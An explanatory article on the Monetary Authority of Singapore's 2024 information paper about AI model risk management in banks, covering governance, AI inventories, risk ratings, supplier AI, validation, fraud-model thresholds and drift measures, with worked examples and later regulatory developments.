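# The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2024 information paper on AI model risk management in banks

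## The 2024 review and the standing of the paper

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and regulates its banks and other financial institutions. In mid-2024 it reviewed how a selection of banks controlled the risks of the artificial intelligence (AI) they used. This was a thematic review, in which a supervisor examines one subject across several institutions. MAS published its observations on 5 December 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, an information paper, which shares findings and creates no legal duties. The 50-page paper describes good practices at those banks, from deciding what counts as AI to switching off a system that has gone wrong.

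MAS thought that some financial institutions might manage AI models much more maturely than others, and it set out to gather good practices that the rest of the industry could use. The review's design and most of its limits follow from that aim.

### Models and model risk

MAS defines a model as a method, system or approach that converts assumptions and input data into quantitative estimates, decisions or recommendations. Examples include a formula that predicts how many borrowers will repay their loans early and a program that scores each card payment for likely fraud. Banks relied on economic, financial and statistical models long before they used AI.

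A wrong model can cost a bank money. If a bank's model predicts that 5% of borrowers will repay early in a given year and 15% do, the money comes back sooner than planned, and the bank may have to lend it again at a lower rate. A sound model can do similar damage if staff misuse it, for instance by applying a model built on data about one country's borrowers to borrowers in another. Model risk management is the set of rules and checks a bank uses to limit such harm. Developers justify their choice of model and test it, someone else checks their work, and the bank monitors the model once it is in use.

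AI makes these checks harder because its results can be less certain. MAS writes that the key difference between AI-based systems and others is the use of one or more AI models, which may make outcomes more uncertain. MAS does not measure this effect, but the technical parts of the paper make its causes fairly clear. In a conventional statistical model, an analyst usually picks a few variables and decides what form the relationship between them takes. A machine learning model learns its parameters from past data. In MAS's example, the model is given customers' incomes, debts and default records, and adjusts its parameters to minimise its error in predicting default. A model with very many parameters may memorise those customers instead of learning a general pattern, and then do badly on new ones. Staff also find it harder to see why a complex model gave a particular answer, so mistakes can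 go unnoticed for longer. And because customers change, a relationship that held when the bank trained the model may not hold two years later.

However, the line between AI and conventional models is blurry. Logistic regression, a long-established technique for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, counts as both under MAS's definitions, and some banks told MAS that uncertain output is a source of risk in both kinds of model. The two differ in degree, which fits with most of the banks' decision to extend the model rules they already had.

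MAS sorts the possible harm from AI into four kinds of risk and gives an example of each:

- Financial risk: inaccurate AI in risk management leads a bank to misjudge its risks and lose money.
- Operational risk: AI that automates financial operations behaves unexpectedly and disrupts a critical process.
- Regulatory risk: AI that supports anti-money-laundering work performs poorly, and the bank fails to comply with regulations.
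- Reputational risk: a chatbot gives customers wrong or inappropriate information, and complaints and bad press follow.

These cases are hypothetical. MAS describes no actual incident at any of the banks, so the list shows which risks concern the regulator but not how often they occur. The categories also overlap, since a system that misses suspicious payments could lead to a penalty, bad publicity and a direct loss.

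### How banks used AI in mid-2024

Most of the AI that MAS found in significant use was conventional machine learning, rather than the generative AI that had been in the news since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In financial risk management, banks used machine learning to spot abnormal market movements and estimate how many borrowers would prepay their loans. They commonly used it to detect fraud and suspicious transactions. Other models predicted what customers would want and personalised product recommendations. In banks' internal operations, AI helped to check customer information, prioritise IT faults and forecast cash withdrawals from ATMs.

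Much of this work used decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether a payment exceeds some amount or goes to a new recipient. The tools that MAS names (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) build many trees in sequence, each designed to correct the errors of the one before. A bank can work out how much each input contributes to such a model's predictions, which is presumably part of the model's appeal to firms that have to justify their decisions.

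MAS thought banks' use of generative AI was at an early stage. Banks mainly wanted it to make staff more productive by helping programmers write code, summarising documents and answering employees' questions from internal records. They were also exploring its use in drafting marketing content, researching investments and detecting emerging risks in text. They were not focusing on customer-facing applications. MAS saw reasons for caution because generative AI can produce plausible but false statements (hallucinations), its outputs are hard to explain, and the data behind it are often opaque.

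The paper describes banks in 2024, and the technology has changed a lot since then. Its examples of current models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026 official attention had turned to AI agents, which take actions to carry out tasks as well as producing answers. In March 2026 MAS and a consortium of 24 firms completed a risk management toolkit that covers "emerging agentic AI" alongside older kinds, according to the official release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). In July MAS was working with the industry on safeguards because agents increasingly carry out tasks autonomously, as Lim (2026) reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*. Financial firms often use agents to review documents, generate structured assessments and tailor insights to individual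 customers, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). In November Gan Kim Yong, the chairman of MAS, announced in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (2026) that one of three national AI missions for finance would be to make transactions by agents safe. These policy announcements and news reports are weaker evidence of what banks do than a supervisor's review, so they show the direction of change since 2024 more clearly than how much has changed.

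### What MAS had published before

The 2024 paper followed six years of less specific work. In 2018 MAS and the financial industry wrote principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for the use of AI and data analytics. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* counts 14 of them. With only principles like these, a bank may agree that a lending model should be fair but have no way of telling whether its own model is. In November 2019 MAS began working with an industry consortium on the Veritas Initiative, which produced assessment methods, a software toolkit and case studies to help firms put FEAT into practice.

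Generative AI then raised problems that these tools did not fully cover. Project MindForge grew out of Veritas to study them, and in November 2023 its first phase, supported by a consortium of banks, produced a risk framework for generative AI. In July 2024, around the time of the thematic review, MAS published an information paper on cyber risks. It covered criminal uses of generative AI, such as deepfakes, phishing and malware, and attacks on a firm's own generative AI, which may leak data or let an outsider manipulate the model.

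The 2024 paper focused on who in a bank approves a model, who checks it, and who notices when it goes wrong. MAS left out general data governance, technology and cyber risk, and the management of outside suppliers, noting that its existing requirements in those areas still applied.

### Notices, guidelines and information papers

MAS issues several kinds of document, and the consequences of ignoring them differ greatly. *Tenets of Effective Regulation* (2010), a MAS monograph on how it designs its rules, lists legislation, regulations, directions and notices as the instruments for legally enforceable rules. The list does not include guidelines or information papers.

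A notice binds every firm in the class it addresses, and breaching one of MAS's notices on money laundering can be a crime. In May 2024 MAS (2024) announced a S$2.5 million penalty on Swiss-Asia Financial Services for breaches of its anti-money-laundering requirements, and stated that each breach of the notice for capital markets firms is an offence. The sum was a composition penalty, which a firm pays to settle an offence without prosecution. For breaches of the laws it administers, MAS can also issue reprimands and prohibition orders, impose civil penalties or refer a case for prosecution, according to its release in Mondo Visione's *Key Regulatory And Enforcement Actions Taken By Monetary Authority Of Singapore* (2025).

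Guidelines carry less force. Those on money laundering accompany the notices and explain how to apply them. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that a firm that departs from guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but that its record of observing them may affect MAS's overall assessment of how risky it is. A poor assessment could plausibly lead to higher requirements, which MAS reserves the power to set for an individual institution where its circumstances justify them. The Guidelines on AI Risk Management belong to this class. MAS issued them on 7 October 2026, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

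An information paper has even less force. The law firm CNPLaw told clients that an earlier one, on private banking in 2014, lacked the force of law and amounted to a suggestion. So a bank breaks no rule simply by disregarding the 2024 paper, though it may break one as a result. If a bank's AI fails to flag suspicious transactions, the bank is responsible under the money-laundering notice whether or not it has read the paper.

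MAS also asks more of firms in some information papers than in others. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS issues information paper on data governance and management practices* reports that MAS expected all banks and finance companies to benchmark themselves against a data governance paper it published earlier in 2024. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Information Paper Outlines Supervisory Expectations and Good Practices* reports that in May 2026 MAS expected firms in the financial advisory industry to benchmark themselves and make improvements. In the AI paper, MAS makes no such demand of banks. Its most direct instruction is that the practices "should generally apply to other financial institutions", which should refer to them when they develop and deploy AI. An insurer or a fund manager could fairly object that MAS had reviewed only banks.

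Lawyers nevertheless treated the paper as something to act on. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024) reached clients within two weeks. In January, K&L Gates' *Managing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the paper's contents as MAS's recommendations, although most of the paper describes what some banks already did. That reading is understandable, because MAS labelled practices "good" and said it was considering supervisory guidance for the following year, which gave firms reason to start early.

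### How much the review can show

MAS does not name the banks, say how many it reviewed, or explain how it chose them or gathered its information. MAS disclosed more in some of its other reviews. Rahmat Lim & Partners note that the data governance paper drew on 2022 and 2023 inspections of the banks MAS classes as systemically important, and that it listed areas for improvement. MAS's *Information Paper on Complaints Management Practices* (2026) also covers areas where firms should strengthen their arrangements. The AI paper mentions weaknesses only in passing, for instance in a footnote about a small number of banks that still kept their records of AI in spreadsheets.

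The paper describes how common its findings were with words such as "one bank", "a few", "some", "most" and "all" instead of numbers. These are hard to interpret without the sample size. If MAS reviewed five banks, "most" could mean three. If it reviewed fifteen, "most" could mean anything from eight to fourteen, and "one bank" would be a much smaller share of the group. The words do give a rough order, so a practice at "most" banks was more common within the group than one at "a few", but they cannot be converted into percentages. Nor can the findings be reliably generalized to Singapore's banks as a whole, since a regulator looking for good practice has every reason to pick banks that are ahead of the others.

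MAS also did not measure results. The paper has no figures for losses avoided, fraud caught or faulty models stopped before release, and it does not compare banks that follow a practice with banks that do not. The fact that a control is common is therefore not evidence that it works, since banks may share it simply because they follow the same foreign guidance. Many of the observations concern what banks' written standards require, but developers under deadline may not meet those standards, and banks have an incentive to describe their compliance favourably to their own regulator.

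Where MAS reports that banks had a control in place, readers can safely infer that at least one large organisation found it possible to run, which is useful for a bank that doubts it can be done. They can't infer this where MAS writes that banks "were exploring" something, as it does for much of the AI that banks buy from suppliers. The paper is also good evidence of what MAS approved of in late 2024, and it draws on a supervisor's access to internal arrangements that banks rarely publish. The parts on generative AI have probably aged worst. MAS warned at the time that those controls would need updating as the technology evolved, and they suited banks that mostly kept a person between the model and the customer.

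## Deciding which AI a bank may use

Before a bank builds or buys an AI system, someone has to decide whether the bank should have it and on what terms. At the banks in the review, existing control functions such as model risk management, technology risk, and legal and compliance still did much of this work. But the risks of a single AI system tend to fall under several of these functions. A chatbot that answers questions about loans could give wrong answers, leak customer data and break rules on financial advice, and a different team might be responsible for each problem.

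To avoid such gaps, a number of banks had set up cross-functional oversight forums. According to MAS, members typically came from data and analytics, risk management, legal and compliance, technology, audit, and the relevant business and corporate functions. The forums were often responsible for setting a consistent framework for AI risk across the bank and evaluating proposed uses that needed input from several functions. They also reviewed whether the bank's rules were keeping up with its use of AI. MAS does not say whether a forum could veto a proposal or only advise on it, which matters a good deal when a profitable business line wants something that risk staff dislike. Including auditors is also slightly awkward, because they may later have to judge arrangements they helped design.

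A number of banks had gathered their AI-related policies into one central guide, and most had reviewed their existing policies and updated them where necessary. Most had also published central principles on matters such as fairness and transparency. Some, apparently fewer, had then mapped the principles to key controls, and the controls to the functions responsible for them. MAS gives no example of such a mapping, but one might start from the principle that lending should be fair. The control could be a test, before release, of whether a credit model wrongly refuses women more often than men. The mapping would name the team that has to run the test, so the bank would know whom to ask if it wasn't done.

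Banks also planned to train staff and senior executives in AI, and some had set up centres of excellence to spread good practice and encourage new uses.

### Identifying AI

A forum can only review AI that it knows about. MAS uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. MAS found that even a widely accepted definition like this one left considerable ambiguity, because AI is a broad and changing field.

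Whether a program counts as AI depends largely on how one reads "infers". A program that multiplies a balance by a fixed interest rate infers nothing. Logistic regression is harder to classify, since an analyst chooses the variables but the computer estimates their weights from past data. If a bank counts it as AI, many old credit models may suddenly need extra paperwork, but if it doesn't, a team could build a logistic regression with hundreds of variables, which few people would find easy to interpret, without having to follow the AI rules.

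Most banks adapted the definitions in their existing model risk policies to cover AI. Some told MAS that they usually looked at whether a model's output was uncertain. This test separates models from ordinary software fairly well, since a payroll program follows a known rule while a loan default model gives an estimate that may be wrong. It does little to separate AI from conventional models, whose outputs are also uncertain. But wrongly labelling a conventional model as AI may not matter much, because the model would have gone through model risk checks anyway.

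The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body with about 150 member firms, later asked MAS to align its guidelines with the OECD definition (ASIFMA, 2026). It also objected to using "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. A shared definition would presumably help banks that operate in many countries, but someone would still have to decide borderline cases.

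The model risk management function could often make the final decision on whether a system counted as AI. It might also run attestations, in which business units formally confirm what AI they use. Some banks had built tools or portals to make classification more consistent. Attestation relies on people knowing what is inside their software and being willing to report it, and they have some reason not to report it if the label "AI" means months of extra review.

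### The AI inventory

Most banks kept a formal AI inventory, a central record of where they used AI, what they had approved it for and who was responsible. An entry generally gave the system's purpose, the type of model and its output, the jurisdiction and scope of use, its current status and its risk rating. It listed people such as the owner, sponsor, users, developers and validators, and recorded approvals and any waivers from the bank's usual standards. It also showed whether the system used personally identifiable information, and which other systems fed it or depended on it. For AI from a supplier, the entry might add the provider, the model version and the endpoints, the addresses the bank's software uses to reach the model.

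The fields on purpose and jurisdiction matter because approval covered only the conditions for which the bank had developed and validated the system. A model approved for choosing who receives a marketing email could easily be reused, untested, to decide who gets a loan. Likewise, MAS says that approval in one jurisdiction should not automatically count in another, where the data and assumptions may differ.

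An inventory cannot by itself stop staff from reusing AI in ways its entry does not allow. Somebody has to check actual use against the entry. A few banks used their inventory systems to track AI through its whole life cycle and set checkpoints along the way, which presumably makes it harder to skip a step. A few also used the inventory to look for combined risks. For example, ten systems that are each rated as minor may together deserve more attention if they all depend on one data feed.

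According to MAS, the few banks that still kept their AI records in spreadsheets ran a greater risk of those records being outdated, and could not automatically track approvals and open issues or identify links between systems. For example, if a developer retrains a model and leaves the bank without updating the spreadsheet, the entry stays out of date until a colleague notices.

Banks typically listed AI models in their ordinary model inventories and tagged them as AI. One bank instead built an inventory organised by use case, which combined the AI model inventory with records from areas such as data, technology and operations. Organising by use case is particularly useful for general-purpose models. One language model might summarise complaints for one team and draft credit assessments for another, and a list of models could easily show it only once even though the second use is much riskier.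 Any errors in the other records would carry over into the combined inventory.

Detailed records also cost money. ASIFMA argued that requiring a full entry for every use, model and supplier feature would be an immense burden and would discourage adoption, and that low-risk uses should need only a few fields. The association was also unsure whether a firm would have to list AI agents separately if they ran on the same system. Shorter entries for low-risk tools seem reasonable, but a bank has to find and rate a tool before it can call it low-risk, so it can't leave these tools out altogether.

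### Rating the risk

A bank uses the risk materiality rating to decide how strictly to control each use of AI, including how deeply validators examine it. For this rating, most banks considered measures of impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the harm that the AI could do to the bank, its customers or others, and a few banks defined it separately for each function. Complexity covers the nature of the model and how new the area or use is. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the AI has and whether people review what it does.

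MAS gives no rule for combining the three dimensions, and the choice of rule can change the controls considerably. In this invented example, a bank scores each dimension from 1 (low) to 3 (high). It has a simple model that automatically refuses some credit applications. Errors could hurt customers and break rules, and nobody reviews the refusals, so the model scores 3 for impact, 1 for complexity and 3 for reliance. The bank's large language model for summarising internal meetings is complex, but little depends on its summaries and attendees correct them, so it scores 1, 3 and 1. The last row of the table shows the credit model after the bank assigns a loan officer to review each refusal.

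| Invented system | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Sum | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-refusal model | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Meeting summariser | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Credit-refusal model with a loan officer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose the bank adds the scores and requires independent validation for any total of 7 or more. Independent validation is an assessment by people who did not build the model and do not share a reporting line with those who did. The original credit model gets one, while the summariser gets only a peer review, which is a lighter check by other developers. If the bank instead uses the highest score and validates every system with a 3, both go to the independent validators, who then spend time on a tool for meeting notes that they could have spent on lending models. Of the 27 possible combinations of scores, 19 include at least one 3, but only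 10 add up to 7 or more. Real systems won't be spread evenly across the combinations, but a bank that uses the highest score should probably expect a longer queue for validation.

Adding the scores can also lead the bank to check a model less thoroughly when the risk hasn't fallen. Once the loan officer reviews refusals, the total falls to 5 and the credit model needs only a peer review. That may be fair if the officer reconsiders each case. But if the officer habitually confirms whatever the model recommends, applicants face the same risk as before.

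A bank could avoid both problems by giving a high rating to anything with an impact of 3, whatever its other scores. ASIFMA took a somewhat similar view when it urged MAS not to make complexity a primary driver of the rating, arguing that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much it relies on it and what the consequences could be. This argument is fairly persuasive for the meeting summariser. But complexity does make errors harder to find, so a bank that drops it from the rating should probably still consider it when choosing tests. MAS kept all three dimensions in the guidelines it proposed in 2025, as Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains.

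Most banks had a process for checking that ratings remained appropriate. For example, the summariser's impact score should rise if the bank starts to use the summaries as the official record of credit decisions. Most banks also had baseline standards that applied to all AI, including systems with low ratings.

### AI from outside suppliers

Banks often know much less about third-party AI than about systems they build themselves. The problem is greatest with generative AI, where most banks used models that an external party had already trained. Suppliers may be reluctant to disclose their training data or algorithms, so a bank may not know what biases a model has or how thoroughly the supplier tested it. Many financial institutions and their suppliers may also rely on the same underlying models, so a fault in one model could affect several banks at once. A bank that buys from three suppliers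 for safety may find that all three depend on the same model.

Most banks extended their controls for in-house AI to third-party AI as far as practicable. A few required approval before a third party could access internal data. Banks were still exploring other ways to address the remaining risks.

As one remedy, banks were adding contract clauses on performance guarantees, data protection and the right to audit the supplier. An audit could in principle reveal what the supplier will not publish, but a supplier that wants to keep its training data secret has good reason to resist the clause or interpret it narrowly. A small bank probably has little leverage over a large technology company. Even with full access to the data, the bank's staff might struggle to predict from a huge collection of text how a model would treat a particular customer.

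Most banks also had processes for suppliers to notify them of new versions. But a supplier may not mention changes it considers immaterial. An update that makes answers slightly shorter may seem trivial to the supplier but remove a warning that the bank needs its customers to see. Some banks were responding with clauses that required notice of any upcoming change. These clauses are clearer, but the bank still has to find out how each change affects its own system.

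Other clauses required suppliers to tell the bank when they added AI to an existing product, or barred them from adding it without the bank's agreement. Without such a clause, a bank might approve an ordinary document tool and later find that it has been sending documents to a language model. But a supplier may not know about AI in parts of the product it bought from someone else. Banks were also surveying suppliers about their use of AI, but these surveys have the same limitation and rely on honest answers.

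Where a supplier would not explain how it had built a model, banks could use what MAS calls compensatory testing. The bank runs the model on various datasets and scenarios to see whether it performs reliably in the bank's own setting or shows signs of bias. This is perhaps the most useful of these remedies because it requires little cooperation from the supplier. But it can only find problems that the bank thinks to test for, and a generative model can receive an enormous range of inputs. The results may also stop being valid when the supplier changes the model.

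The last resort was a fallback plan for when the AI fails or the supplier withdraws support, such as a backup system or a manual process. Staff may be unable to handle by hand the much greater volume of work the AI had been doing. MAS notes that a backup might be another AI system, in which case the bank should check that the two don't share an underlying model. One bank's plan also can't do much about the wider concentration of risk, because if a widely used model fails, many firms may turn to the same few alternatives at once.

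Despite these difficulties, the final guidelines of October 2026 hold firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

### Limits on generative AI

Most banks also restricted how generative AI could be used. Partly as a precaution, they focused on tools for staff and held off on applications that would deal directly with customers without a human in the loop. For example, an employee might use a model to draft a reply to a customer but would have to read it before sending it. Banks told MAS that this approach let them learn what the technology could do while limiting the harm from hallucinations. They also limited which classes of data staff could use with generative AI, and some had risk controllers from several functions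 check a system at key stages of its life cycle.

Banks continued to require human oversight when generative AI helped to make decisions. The protection this gives depends on what the person can see. An employee who has not read a customer's complaint can judge only whether a summary of it sounds plausible, and hallucinations often do. Reading the complaint first would let the employee check the summary's accuracy, but the summary would then save little time. Banks put a lot of effort into training users on the tools' limitations, which should help.

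Most banks had clear policies for generative AI pilots, which typically limited how long a pilot could run and how many people could take part. A pilot might also have success criteria, conditions of use, and close monitoring for unusual outputs or use outside the agreed scope. Success criteria are especially valuable if the bank sets them in advance, because a team that has spent months on a tool will be tempted to call almost any result a success.

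The limits on a pilot reduce the damage that a bad tool can do, but they also reduce what the bank can learn. In a hypothetical pilot, 50 employees each ask the tool ten questions a day for 60 working days and get 30,000 answers. If the tool makes a certain serious error once in 100,000 answers on average, there is about a 74% chance that the error never appears in the pilot. If the bank then gives the tool to 5,000 employees who use it equally often, the error will occur about once every two working days.

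## Testing, deploying and monitoring AI

After a bank approves a use of AI, it still has to build a system that works, have someone else check it, and notice if it later stops working. Most banks in the review added stricter requirements to their baseline standards where the risk rating was high or the use called for them. To illustrate these steps, suppose a bank is building a model that scores each card payment for likely fraud, and staff will check every payment that scores above a cut-off.

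### Data and choice of model

Developers of a fraud detection model start with past payments that the bank has labelled as fraudulent or genuine. MAS reports that banks expected training and test data to represent the full range of conditions a model would run in, including stressed ones. A model trained only on data from ordinary months may flag thousands of genuine payments during the December sales. The labels can also be wrong. If a customer never notices a fraudulent payment, it stays in the data as a genuine one, and the model learns to let similar payments through.

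Developers then turn the raw records into features, the attributes that the model uses, such as how far a payment differs from the customer's usual spending. A few banks kept prepared features in a central store for other teams to reuse. This saves work and makes models more consistent, but an error in a shared feature affects every model that uses it.

Most banks required developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Some also made them build a simpler "challenger" model to measure how much the extra complexity improved results. For example, a fraud team might want to use hundreds of decision trees, with logistic regression as the challenger. If the trees catch 82 of 100 frauds in the test data and the regression catches 80 with the same number of false alarms, the difference could easily be luck, and the regression is easier to explain. One weakness is that developers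 who prefer the complex model have little reason to tune the challenger well.

Complex models are also more prone to overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and does badly on new cases. Banks limited this by restricting the number and depth of decision trees, for instance, and by testing on data the model had not seen. In cross-validation, developers might split the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. An out-of-time test uses data from a different period, which is probably more informative for fraud because scammers change their methods and a random split mixes old methods with new ones.

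Banks might also alter inputs slightly to see how much the score changes, look for patterns in the errors, compare results between customer groups, and test the model on extreme values.

### Choosing a threshold

A fraud model can miss fraudulent payments or flag legitimate ones, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In this invented example, a bank tests two cut-offs on 10,000 payments, 100 of which are fraudulent.

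| Cut-off | Frauds caught | Genuine payments flagged | Share of fraud caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80 | 200 | 80% | 80 of 280, or 28.6% |
| Lower | 95 | 900 | 95% | 95 of 995, or 9.5% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The higher cut-off classifies 97.8% of payments correctly, but a model that never flags anything would classify 99% correctly. MAS notes that a bank that wants to detect as much fraud as possible should focus on missed fraud, even if this means more false alarms.

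The lower cut-off catches 15 more frauds but adds 700 false alarms, or about 47 for each extra fraud. If each check costs S$5, the 715 extra flags cost S$3,575, so the change saves money only if the extra frauds would have cost the bank more than about S$238 each on average. This calculation leaves out the annoyance to 700 customers whose cards don't work.

MAS writes that developers and validators should agree on the thresholds for acceptable performance and document them. For this model, they might set a minimum share of fraud caught and a maximum number of false alarms. Involving validators stops developers from setting the standard for their own work. But neither group pays for missed fraud or handles complaints about genuine payments being blocked, so the manager responsible for both should probably agree to the thresholds too.

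### Explanations, fairness and records

All the banks had added explainability to their development standards. A global explanation identifies the inputs that matter most to a model overall, while a local one identifies the inputs behind a single result. In MAS's example, a high transaction value may be the strongest sign of fraud in general, but the model may flag a small payment because one party is in an unfamiliar location.

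SHAP, a common method for both kinds, divides a score among the inputs. Suppose a typical payment scores 1%. A large amount alone raises the score to 5%, an unfamiliar country alone raises it to 11%, and both together raise it to 25%. The amount adds 4 points if SHAP counts it first and 14 if it counts it second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 9 points. The country adds 10 or 20 points and gets 15, which brings the total to the full increase of 24 points. LIME, another common method, explains a single result by training a second model to imitate the original for that case and reading the explanation from the second model. The explanation can mislead if the imitation is poor. Both methods show which inputs affected a score, but not whether the model was right to use them that way.

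Developers also had to assess whether the important inputs made business sense and justify keeping any that did not. This should remove some accidental patterns, though it could discourage developers from using a real pattern that nobody had noticed. Some banks set a minimum level of explainability for each use, and could reserve the strictest minimum for credit decisions. Others let a system's owners and users decide what level was acceptable and justify their choice.

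For uses that could significantly affect individuals, most banks also made a formal fairness assessment, which generally had four steps:

1. List protected attributes, such as gender, race and age.
2. Check whether the model uses any of them, or a close proxy, and identify the groups it might systematically disadvantage.
3. Where necessary, measure how far its decisions disadvantage those groups.
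4. Where necessary, justify the use of the protected attributes, for instance by comparing the model's performance with and without them.

Suppose including age helps the fraud model catch two more frauds in every 100, but doubles the rate at which it flags genuine payments by customers over 70. The fourth step requires the bank to decide whether the gain is worth that harm. The second step is the weakest, because a model that uses neither age nor an obvious proxy may still infer age from many clues, such as where and when people shop. Comparing false alarms between age groups would reveal this, so a bank should probably do it even if the second step finds nothing. But it can't compare groups by attributes it doesn't record, which may well include race.

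Finally, developers had to record enough for someone else to reproduce the model. The records typically covered the data and how developers processed and split it, the code and software versions, the settings, the test results and the reasons for choosing the final model. They might also include the random seed, which sets the random numbers used at the start of training. Without it, another team could follow every other step and get a slightly different model.

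### Validation and peer review

Independent validators review the developers' work and records, check that the model performs as intended, and agree on fixes for any problems before release. One bank required independent validation for all AI and varied its depth according to the risk rating. Most others required it only for higher-risk AI and used peer review for the rest.

Peer reviewers were usually developers from another team in the same unit or reporting line. They may know the technology very well and be good at finding coding errors, but they are more likely than outsiders to share the builders' assumptions. If the whole unit treats unreported fraud as genuine payments, a colleague may not think to question it. Peer reviewers may also hesitate to delay a launch their manager wants. If the bank has mistakenly rated a dangerous system low-risk, peer review may be the only check before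 release.

On validators' independence, MAS cites SR 11-7, US guidance from 2011 under which validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using a model and no stake in the result. US regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and matching documents from two other agencies. Validation must still generally come before first use, but banks may make exceptions for urgent needs if they have compensating controls, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for not complying. Singapore's 2026 Guidelines do cover generative AI, and their life cycle requirements apply from 7 October 2028,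 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

### Deployment and monitoring

A fraud-detection model can pass validation and still fail when engineers connect it to live payments, for example if the live system records amounts in cents but the training data used dollars. Some banks therefore ran extra checks for selected high-risk uses, such as trials with limited live data or a limited number of users. These trials are good at exposing faults that affect many payments, but are worse at measuring how much fraud the model catches, because fraud is rare. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a trial on 1,000 payments will include only about ten frauds.

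All the banks monitored their AI after release, generally with the measures they had used in development and validation. Some set tiered thresholds. If a fraud model is expected to catch 80% of fraud, for example, a bank might investigate when the rate falls to 77%, retrain the model at 74% and consider rebuilding it at 65%. An early warning gives staff time to act before customers suffer much harm. But thresholds set too close to normal performance will produce frequent false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore.

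The banks generally had standards for fallback plans, particularly for AI in high-risk or critical functions. A few also had kill switches for mission-critical AI, which deactivate a system that exceeds the bank's risk tolerance. MAS gives trading as an example. A kill switch on a fraud model would be dangerous without a fallback, because the bank would have to either let every payment through or stop them all. The fallback might be an older set of rules that catches less fraud but behaves predictably.

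Banks also revalidated AI already in use, more often and more thoroughly for critical systems. Most banks required control functions to approve significant changes beforehand. A new model architecture might need in-depth revalidation, while retraining the same model on recent data might need only a performance check. Banks kept earlier versions of the model, its data and its settings so they could restore them if an update made things worse.

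This process can be too slow for fraud detection, because scammers try to evade the model. Some banks therefore let certain models update themselves, and a few called this "dynamic AI". Developers had to justify this and define what could change. For example, they might allow automatic retraining on newer data but not changes to the model's architecture or main settings. These limits make updates more predictable but not necessarily safe. If scammers find a kind of payment that nobody reports, each round of retraining may make the model more likely to classify such payments as genuine. Banks also added checks on data quality and drift and set stricter alert thresholds, which should help if the problem shows up in the data.

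### Measuring drift

It takes time to find out how much fraud a model misses, since the bank may learn of a missed fraud only when the customer complains. Changes in the data can give an earlier warning. MAS names the population stability index (PSI) as a common measure of how far a distribution has moved. The bank sorts cases into bands, compares each band's share now with its share when the bank built the model, and calculates:

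PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bank divides the model's fraud scores into three bands.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
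| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

A PSI of 0.1 usually indicates a moderate difference and 0.2 a severe one, according to Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, so 0.063 would probably not trigger an alert. But the result depends on the choice of bands, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. If the bank merged the middle and high bands, the same change would give a PSI of 0.041. The index also doesn't depend on the order of the bands, so it doesn't distinguish a small rise in scores from a large one. And an increase in fraud could produce the same PSI as a model that has begun to score honest customers wrongly, so someone still has to find the cause.

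MAS also calls the characteristic stability index (CSI) a common measure of concept drift, which it defines as a change in the relationship between the inputs and what the model predicts. This appears to be a mistake, because the CSI measures shifts in the distribution of an input, which is data drift under MAS's own definitions. The CSI is the PSI calculated on one of a model's inputs, as both Machine Learning Plus and Burning Cost's *Part 5* explain. The Characteristic report described in SAS's *Types of Performance Monitoring* also detects shifts in the distribution of variables.

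If fraudsters switch from large payments to small ones while the overall shares of small, medium and large payments stay the same, the CSI for payment size is zero, even though the relationship between size and fraud has changed. A bank that relied on the CSI to watch for concept drift could therefore miss the kind of change that scammers try to bring about. To detect it, the bank has to compare the model's predictions with confirmed cases of fraud.

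### Testing generative AI

Most of these tests require answers that the bank can eventually mark right or wrong, such as whether a payment was fraudulent. Generative AI is harder to test because two good summaries of a complaint may have few words in common, and nobody can test every complaint a customer might write. MAS also found a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI's outputs or assessing their fairness. Banks applied their existing standards where they could, but they also needed other tests.

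The more advanced banks tested AI at up to three levels. Standalone assessments examine the model itself, usually with public benchmarks. They are cheap and help narrow down the choice of model, but a model that summarises news well may do badly on complaints full of a bank's product names. Functional assessments test a model on the bank's own tasks, such as finding information in its records. End-to-end assessments test the whole system, which may combine several models, and can catch faults in how the parts work together. When a system fails one of these tests, however, it may be hard to tell which part was responsible.

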